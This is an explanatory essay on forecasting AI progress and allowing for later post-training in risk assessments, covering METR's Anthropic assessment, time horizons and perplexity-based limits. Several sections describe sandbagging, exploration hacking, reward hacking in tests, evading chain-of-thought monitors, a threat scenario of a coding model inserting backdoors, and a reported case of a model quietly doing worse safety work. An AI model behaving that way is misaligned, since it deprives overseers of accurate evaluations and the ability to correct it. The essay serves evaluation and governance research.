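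This partly reverses the approach of the first reasoning models, which reached higher scores with much the same base model by writing far more, so every answer took more computing power. A stronger base model can do some of the reasoning steps internally and answer sooner. Earlier OpenAI research, which Inc. Russia also describes, found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain. The small model used more computing power, but its longer chain gave a monitor more to read.

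A company that answers millions of requests has reason to prefer a shorter chain of reasoning because it saves money. But this weakens oversight, since people can't catch a plan by reading the model's reasoning if the model never writes it down. The researchers caution that a model's greater ability to control its written reasoning doesn't prove that it is deceptive. In some tests, models with more of this ability were no better at evading a monitor.

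## How does the lack of a bound affect forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters don't know how far post-training can take a model. A proven limit would let them rule out some outcomes in which AI progresses quickly. Without one, they have to keep giving those outcomes some weight, although the lack of a proof is not evidence that they are possible.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI reaches some milestone within five years, and has three hypotheses about post-training:

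| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of the milestone if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only elicits existing abilities | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| It also teaches new combinations near the edge of competence | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| It allows open-ended learning | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The total is about 31%. Open-ended learning has a fifth of the weight but accounts for nearly half of the total. If a theorem ruled it out, the other two weights would rise to 37.5% and 62.5%, and the total would fall to about 21%.

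Theorists' failure to find such a theorem should hardly change the weights. A proof covering every efficient method might have to settle P versus NP first, so we would expect to have no proof yet even if open-ended learning were impossible. If there were a 2% chance that someone would have proved it impossible by now, given that it is, the absence of a proof would raise the weight on open-ended learning from 20% to 20.3%.

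A theorem about a single method would also change the forecast less than the example suggests, because developers could switch methods. A theorem about post-training alone would not rule out reaching the milestone through better pre-training.

### The laboratories' bet

Forecasters disagree mostly about the last row of the table. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories' bet on training a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments. Each environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project, with an automatic test of success. The laboratories expect the model to become a general problem solver that can work on an open-ended task for weeks and recover from its mistakes.

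Models learn far less from each example than people do. Supporters of the bet reply that a lab trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so they care more about how well the model learns within a session. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a model's context could hold six months of work, the model might not need to change its parameters on the job.

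Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that this will work. He pointed out that AI laboratories were paying for environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that could do 95% of knowledge-work jobs is not close. One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for that, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day.

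Patel partly accepts another explanation for the laboratories' spending. Millions of users need models that can use Excel, so it makes sense to teach a model Excel once in training, even if it could learn on the job. Training environments for common tools are therefore weak evidence about how well models generalise, though environments for obscure tasks at particular companies would be stronger evidence.

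In June 2026 Patel added that tasks must be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, yet models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block them from practising on its checkout page. Laboratories can build replicas of common websites, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write those replicas. Nobody can build a replica of an election, a court case or a new company. GRPO trains a model by comparing many answers to the same question, but a candidate for office gets one attempt, and the result may take months to arrive.

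Scale AI's head of product for reinforcement learning environments also sees limited generalisation, saying that skills carry over to some extent but that there are "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). He said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells training data and has a commercial interest in the view that generalisation is limited, because a model that generalised well would need fewer environments.

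Toby Ord bases his forecast on cost instead. He expects progress from adding computing power to slow, because reinforcement learning yields little information per hour of computation and developers have already made the cheap early increases. Patel cited Ord's estimate and wrote that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had no well-fitted public trend. Khatri and colleagues had published such a trend two months earlier, but it predicts performance on more problems of the kind used in training, not on the other kinds of work Patel was asking about.

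### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. In their own project, CRUX, they gave agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

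A similar gap exists within programming. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half. If a benchmark score of 70% falls to 35% under that stricter standard, the benchmark overstates how useful the agent is, though it could still accurately measure how fast agents are improving.

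The proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, since a program can check a proof. For the example at the start, their view implies that a forecaster needs separate numbers for a solved mathematical problem and a research programme that experts respect, because the two milestones may depend on different hypotheses in the table. In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself.

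### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether that had begun. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its main conclusion, quoted by thezvi, is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

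The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, benchmark scores rose as much in one year as in the previous two. The estimate depends on unreleased models as well as public ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

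METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's view that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this.

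Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

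The result is therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about its breadth. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check, so a doubling on such tasks is compatible with the last two hypotheses in the table and with Kapoor and colleagues' gap. METR saw separate data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, but the public has little basis for judging how much of the gain came from post-training.

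### From twice the pace to much faster

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the rate of progress implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation uses effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. If computation and methods had contributed equally to progress, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Cotra estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast.

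Better methods need both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, progress on methods is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

If research speed grows with the square root of labour, doing research two to three times as fast with the same compute takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The estimate is sensitive to the exponent on labour. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold speed-up would need only about 5 times the labour, and if it were 0.3, it would need 39 times.

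According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a similar figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and an earlier trial supports that caution. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it, according to the trial's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

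If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A theorem showing that better methods soon stop helping could rule out such a fast outcome, however much labour AI supplied. Without such a theorem, the case against the extrapolation has to rest on practical bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in that conclusion.

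### Forecasts that follow a trend

Many forecasts avoid the question of how post-training works. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark suits both very weak and very strong models. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from seconds to eight hours, using human working time as the common scale.

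METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that it had doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from there would take about three years at the slower rate and a year and a half at the faster one.

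Better base models, new reinforcement learning recipes and longer answers all raise the time horizon. Extending the trend line assumes that their combined effect will keep growing as before. A forecaster can do this without a theory of post-training, which helps because nobody has a complete one, but cannot use the line to predict when the causes will change.

Trends in AI progress changed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. A forecast that extended a single line from the earlier models would have underestimated later progress. Epoch AI can't attribute the faster improvement to reinforcement learning alone, because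 developers also began to use more computation to generate answers at about the same time.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. If so, the result would support Patel's view that training helps mainly with what it covers. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

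The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models the research process. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa simplified its model to eight parameters and estimated that 99% of AI research and development would be automated by around 2032. Models of this type can include post-training through effective compute, where a new recipe that reaches the same score with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

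Expressing an improvement in training methods as a gain in effective compute assumes that more computation could have produced the same result. The theorems on reinforcement learning describe cases where no realistic amount of computation would do so, although switching to rewards for individual steps might solve the problem quickly. A forecasting model based on effective compute can account for such a jump afterwards but cannot predict it.

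### How far to trust the time horizon

A model with a long horizon at 50% success can still be unreliable. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from nearly five hours to 27 minutes when METR required 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models in February and March 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons has stayed roughly constant, so the 80% horizon is growing at a similar rate but remains shorter.

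The 12-hour figure had a range of 5 to 61 hours. Four months of growth from Opus 4.5's horizon would give about 7 hours at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, so the measurement is consistent with both trends. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, which is reward hacking in the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that about a third of the tasks in the largest of the three sets have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. A constant share of leaked answers would raise the whole line without making it steeper, so the trend would be wrong only if leaks or cheating became more or less common over time.

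### What happened to earlier predictions

Ord's October 2025 essay seemed to imply that progress would slow, but over the next year it did not, and at Anthropic it sped up. This does not refute the essay's claim, which was about progress from adding computing power, because METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing. METR's data through October 2026 show no sign of this, but the prediction extends through 2027.

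Patel's main predictions are that by 2030 there will be large progress on learning from experience and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build human-level AI. That argument is now weaker, because METR's findings suggest that AI can speed up research a great deal under human direction, without being an automated researcher.

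He also wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines expect. Revenue gives a rough check on this. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration would occur even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI grew faster than before. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue does.

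Forecasts of fast progress have a mixed record too. Before METR's early-2025 trial, machine learning experts predicted that AI would cut developers' time by 38%, but developers took longer with it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that later models do speed developers up. The experts may have been right that AI would save time, but too early.

More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi also judges METR's result to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra retracts a forecast that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February, agents had completed some well-specified projects, such as a web browser and a compiler, that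 would take a person weeks or months.

These cases suggest that extrapolating recent trends has worked better over the past two years than predicting when they would end, but there are too few cases to rank forecasting methods. Most of the evidence for a surge also comes from programming, mathematics and one company.

### What should change a forecast

Ordinary evidence can change a forecast as much as a theorem would. For example, a forecaster might think the chance that expert reviewers start accepting papers that agents produce in tests like CRUX is 10% under elicitation only, 30% under new combinations and 60% under open-ended learning. If the reviewers do start accepting them, the weights on the three hypotheses become 10%, 50% and 40%, and the chance of the milestone rises from 31% to about 44%. If they still reject the papers, it falls to about 25%.

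The most informative results would come from tasks that developers have not trained on. Faster progress on WeirdML, or on work for which nobody has built a training environment, would support the laboratories' bet, provided that developers had not added similar tasks to training. Success on month-long projects by a model trained only on tasks of a few hours would be stronger evidence, because Patel doubts that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones. He bases this doubt on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on contexts longer than those in their training, and he admits that he may be reading too much into it.

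If laboratories stopped buying training environments for each new application while their models kept improving at those applications, that would be good evidence of general skill. Continued growth in demand for specialised environments would be evidence against it.

The most useful evidence about the feedback loop is work that AI does on the central parts of model training without human direction. Reports of personal productivity are less useful unless someone collects them carefully. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* stated in advance that such a gain would radically shorten its author's timelines. It called for surveys of employees who understand exactly what the question means, preferably run by an outside party. By October, Anthropic's staff had reported three times that gain, but in informal Slack polls that did not meet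 these conditions.

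## How do risk assessments allow for later training?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to make a forecast too. Its tests show what the model does now, but the company or its users may train the model further, and the decision has to hold until the next test. A release is safe if, roughly,

$$\text{tested ability} + \text{ability the test missed} + \text{later gains} \;<\; \text{dangerous level}.$$

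Evaluators can measure the first term. The other two are harder to estimate, and without a general limit on post-training, nobody can calculate the third from the base model.

### Training a model in order to test it

Evaluators can train the model on the dangerous task, or on a harmless task that resembles it, to find ability that ordinary tests miss. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when the resulting score is an upper limit on what the model will do in use.

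Its example is a coding model that might put backdoors (hidden ways in) into a company's software. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors inserted over a whole deployment. It then writes programming problems like those the model would face in real use, and monitors the model in the same way. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) gets the model to attack as well as it can on these problems. The developer uses the results to estimate how many backdoors the model could insert in practice.

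If the danger comes from people, the red team stands in for them, and the score is an upper limit if the team is at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. The harder case is sandbagging, in which the model itself deliberately does badly on a test. The evaluators then have to train the sandbagging away, which requires three things:

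- A model that sandbags on the test must also sandbag on the training tasks.
- Sandbagging must lower its training score.
- Training must then remove the behaviour.

Each of these conditions can fail. The first can fail if the model sandbags on only one task. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on a random five and tests on the rest, there is a 50% chance that training leaves out that task. The second can fail when people write the example answers, because a model may do better with a strategy that no person would use. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. The third can fail when sandbagging is rare. A model that sandbags on one training task in a thousand can raise its average score by at most 0.1% by stopping, so training rewards it very little for doing so.

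Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a promising strategy so that training never reinforces it. Redwood Research thinks evaluators can often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try.

Evaluators can also make the opposite error, because training on the tested task can teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already had. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in a prompt. An evaluator would learn little from this about whether the model had hidden skills before the training. But the result would be relevant to misuse, because outsiders who can train the model could teach it the same skill.

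The post's author thought that models of the time could not sandbag selectively. If so, just prompting a model that never refuses would be enough. That inability became harder to assume after OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research, although the company saw no evidence that this was strategic.

### Recovering abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can test how well fine-tuning reveals a model's abilities by hiding an ability and trying to recover it. In experiments with "password-locked" models, they train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators who don't have the password then fine-tune the model, and the researchers compare its performance with how well the original model performs when given the password. A few good demonstrations have often been enough to recover most of the hidden ability.

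This fits an argument from Redwood Research. The model already has the skill, so training only has to remove a rule such as "do badly here", which should take few examples because the rule is simple. Learning the skill from scratch could take far more.

The experiments can't show that fine-tuning recovers every hidden ability. Researchers built these models to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform in ordinary training might do so in a different way. Researchers also need to know a model's full score to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered it. If nobody has ever seen the model use an ability, there is no full score to compare with.

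### Weights that anyone can train

All of these tests assume that the model and the methods for using it stay the same. When they change, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests and restrict access if the results are worse. Redwood Research recommends such periodic retesting, but it depends on keeping the weights (the model's parameters) secure. Anthropic has begun to train sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

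A developer that publishes a model's weights can rerun its tests later, but it can't withdraw the model. Its red team would have to stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model, including people using methods that nobody has invented yet. The post concludes that a developer probably can't build such a team.

An accurate test can lead to a wrong risk assessment if post-training methods improve after the test. Suppose that the best current methods get a published model to complete a dangerous task 5% of the time, and that better methods double the odds of success every year. After five years, the model would succeed 63% of the time.

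Distillation makes the effect of later training harder to predict, because the stronger models that could teach a published model keep improving after its release. An evaluator can only try the teachers that exist today. A criminal might still train the older model rather than use a stronger one directly, because the stronger model's developer may monitor its use or refuse access, while nobody can monitor a private copy of the older one.

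### How much can later methods add?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express such gains in a common unit. Their "post-training enhancements" include prompts, tools and ways of choosing between answers, as well as further training. For each enhancement, they asked how much more training computation a model would need to perform as well without it. If the original model took $C$ to train and a model that matched the enhanced one would take $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

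| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
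| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tasks | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the figures are minimums taken from other people's experiments. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version that took about 26 times as much computation to train. The comparison doesn't show how large a model the smaller one could have beaten.

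Other figures come from a formula. In one experiment, grading every step of a solution instead of only the answer made a verifier better at picking correct solutions, which raised the success rate by 8 points. Using 200 times as much computation in pre-training had raised it by 20 points. If multiplying computation by the same factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times as much computation. On the same assumption, one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark is equivalent to using 1.2 million times as much. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these results implausibly high, so the unit is too rough for calculating a safety margin.

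It is also unclear how the gains combine. Two enhancements with a gain of 10 each might give a gain of 100 together, or only 10 if they correct the same mistakes. Whatever the exact gain, the low cost matters because very few organisations can train a leading model from scratch, but many could afford to improve one. The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, which was enough for some enhancements, is $5,000.

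These estimates predate reasoning models. Newer data also show large gains, but not as equivalent amounts of computation. The most direct example is the 22-point rise on Anthropic's capabilities index from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in the base model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its own index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI also uses the index to distinguish gains due to more computation from gains due to better software, but the software gains include improvements to pre-training.

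An evaluator who can predict where later training will improve a model may not need to know the size of the gain. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model tended to improve performance on the same problems. Models already trained from that base predicted these gains better than signals available before any training. An evaluator's own run should therefore help predict where other people's runs will produce gains. But the pattern was specific to the base model, so the evaluator has to repeat the work for each new one, and a new training method might produce gains on different problems.

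### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for ability that a test misses and ability that later methods add. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, a test might miss 10 points of ability, and new methods might add 15 points before the next test. The developer should then introduce safeguards at 25%. Testing twice as often would reduce the 15-point allowance, perhaps by half. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin has to cover all later improvement, because the weights can't be recalled if a later test finds a danger.

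Assessors need a basis for both the 10 and the 15. Password-locked models give some evidence about the 10. The 15 is a forecast of progress in post-training, and such forecasts have recently been too low more often than too high.

Many company frameworks start by defining what level of ability would be dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. A developer might test for this by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model. The result applies to the model tested. Developers still have to decide how far below the intolerable level safeguards should begin.

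Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that efforts to regulate advanced AI in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pre-training runs. That assumption can fail. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to a figure that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic released that December. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered those models.

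Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a US law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. UA.News reports that the proposal also includes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and a regulator that could block a release. If "training run" included post-training, each assessment would only have to allow for the gains from one run. The law could not limit the allowance in this way for models with published weights, which people can train on their own computers.

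### A limit on the base model

In a company post on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on values of log-perplexity and other measurements that they would not pass until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. He expects models with a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7 to have new transformative abilities that he can't predict, to be harder to audit and to be better at recognising tests. The model that began to solve open mathematics problems scored about 0.76. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

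Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call perplexity, used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. They argue that a company acting alone puts itself at a disadvantage by being cautious. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, without knowing whether its competitors were working to similar standards.

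One advantage of prediction error is that a developer can track it during pre-training, before the base model becomes a product. It has also remained useful from GPT-2 onwards, while benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. It reflects improvements in training methods too, which a limit on computation would miss. Cotra called it a natural measure to build limits around, in remarks that thezvi collected.

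But risk depends on the finished model. Let $K(L)$ be the highest level of a dangerous ability that any feasible post-training can produce from a base model with log-perplexity $L$, and let $D$ be the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. A limit at $L$ prevents the danger only if

$$K(L) < D.$$

No theorem gives a value for $K(L)$. The proved limits on reinforcement learning depend on coverage and on the feedback, and log-perplexity determines neither.

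Even if Pachocki is right that post-training only elicits abilities, risk assessments still have to allow for later training. A limit on the base model would then limit the abilities that post-training could elicit, but nobody knows how extensive those abilities are. If developers took years to make full use of GPT-4's abilities, a base model just inside the limit could also have many abilities that nobody has elicited yet.

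### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He calls prediction loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it: prediction loss misses much of what makes a finished model capable, it is easy to game, and using it this way would give laboratories a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. A good base model can therefore be relied on for a minimum level of performance, but setting a safety limit requires knowing the maximum.

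A developer might game the limit by training less on the kind of text used in the test. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's sample, which is code, is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. Because the boundary between pre-training and post-training is a convention, a developer could also stop pre-training just inside the limit, record the score, and use the remaining data in a later stage. A rule could require measurement after every stage of next-token training, but a developer could still add worked solutions through instruction tuning.

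The third drawback, which affects safety as well as speed, is that reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking. Replacing some pre-training with more reinforcement learning might therefore produce a model that is just as capable but less trustworthy. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, its largest. This supports the argument only weakly, because the models differ in more than size, and Kaplan points out that larger models are also better at recognising tests, which could lower their scores.

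*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports from Anthropic's reply that laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. In a recent small example, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the lost time.

Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit on log-perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. A limit on the base model could still slow progress if post-training were producing only part of that progress, or if gains from post-training were becoming more expensive. Slower progress would give people time to improve monitoring, but it would not ensure that models stayed below a particular level of danger.

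### Limits on tested abilities

Kaplan would rather measure the finished model. He proposes a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the laboratories. He also supports a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. The three possible kinds of limit fail in different ways:

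| Limit on | When a developer knows the value | What can increase risk without moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training computation | Before training | Better methods, and all post-training |
| Log-perplexity of the base model | During pre-training | Reinforcement learning, tools and longer answers |
| Tested abilities | After training | Abilities the tests miss, and further training |

A limit on tested abilities would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, because tests measure the effects of post-training that has already taken place, though they can't measure what later post-training will add. Such a limit also depends on good elicitation, and a developer close to it would have a reason not to search thoroughly for more ability, which is one argument for outside auditors. An index that averages many benchmarks might change little when a model acquires one dangerous skill, so tests for specific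 dangerous skills would also be needed.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can combine the two approaches. It can use log-perplexity to identify an unusually strong base model early, then test what the model can do after each round of post-training. Once the weights are public, neither measurement puts a limit on what other people can train the model to do. Before publishing the weights, the developer has to decide how much improvement to allow for, which requires an estimate of $K(L)$ for methods that may not exist yet.
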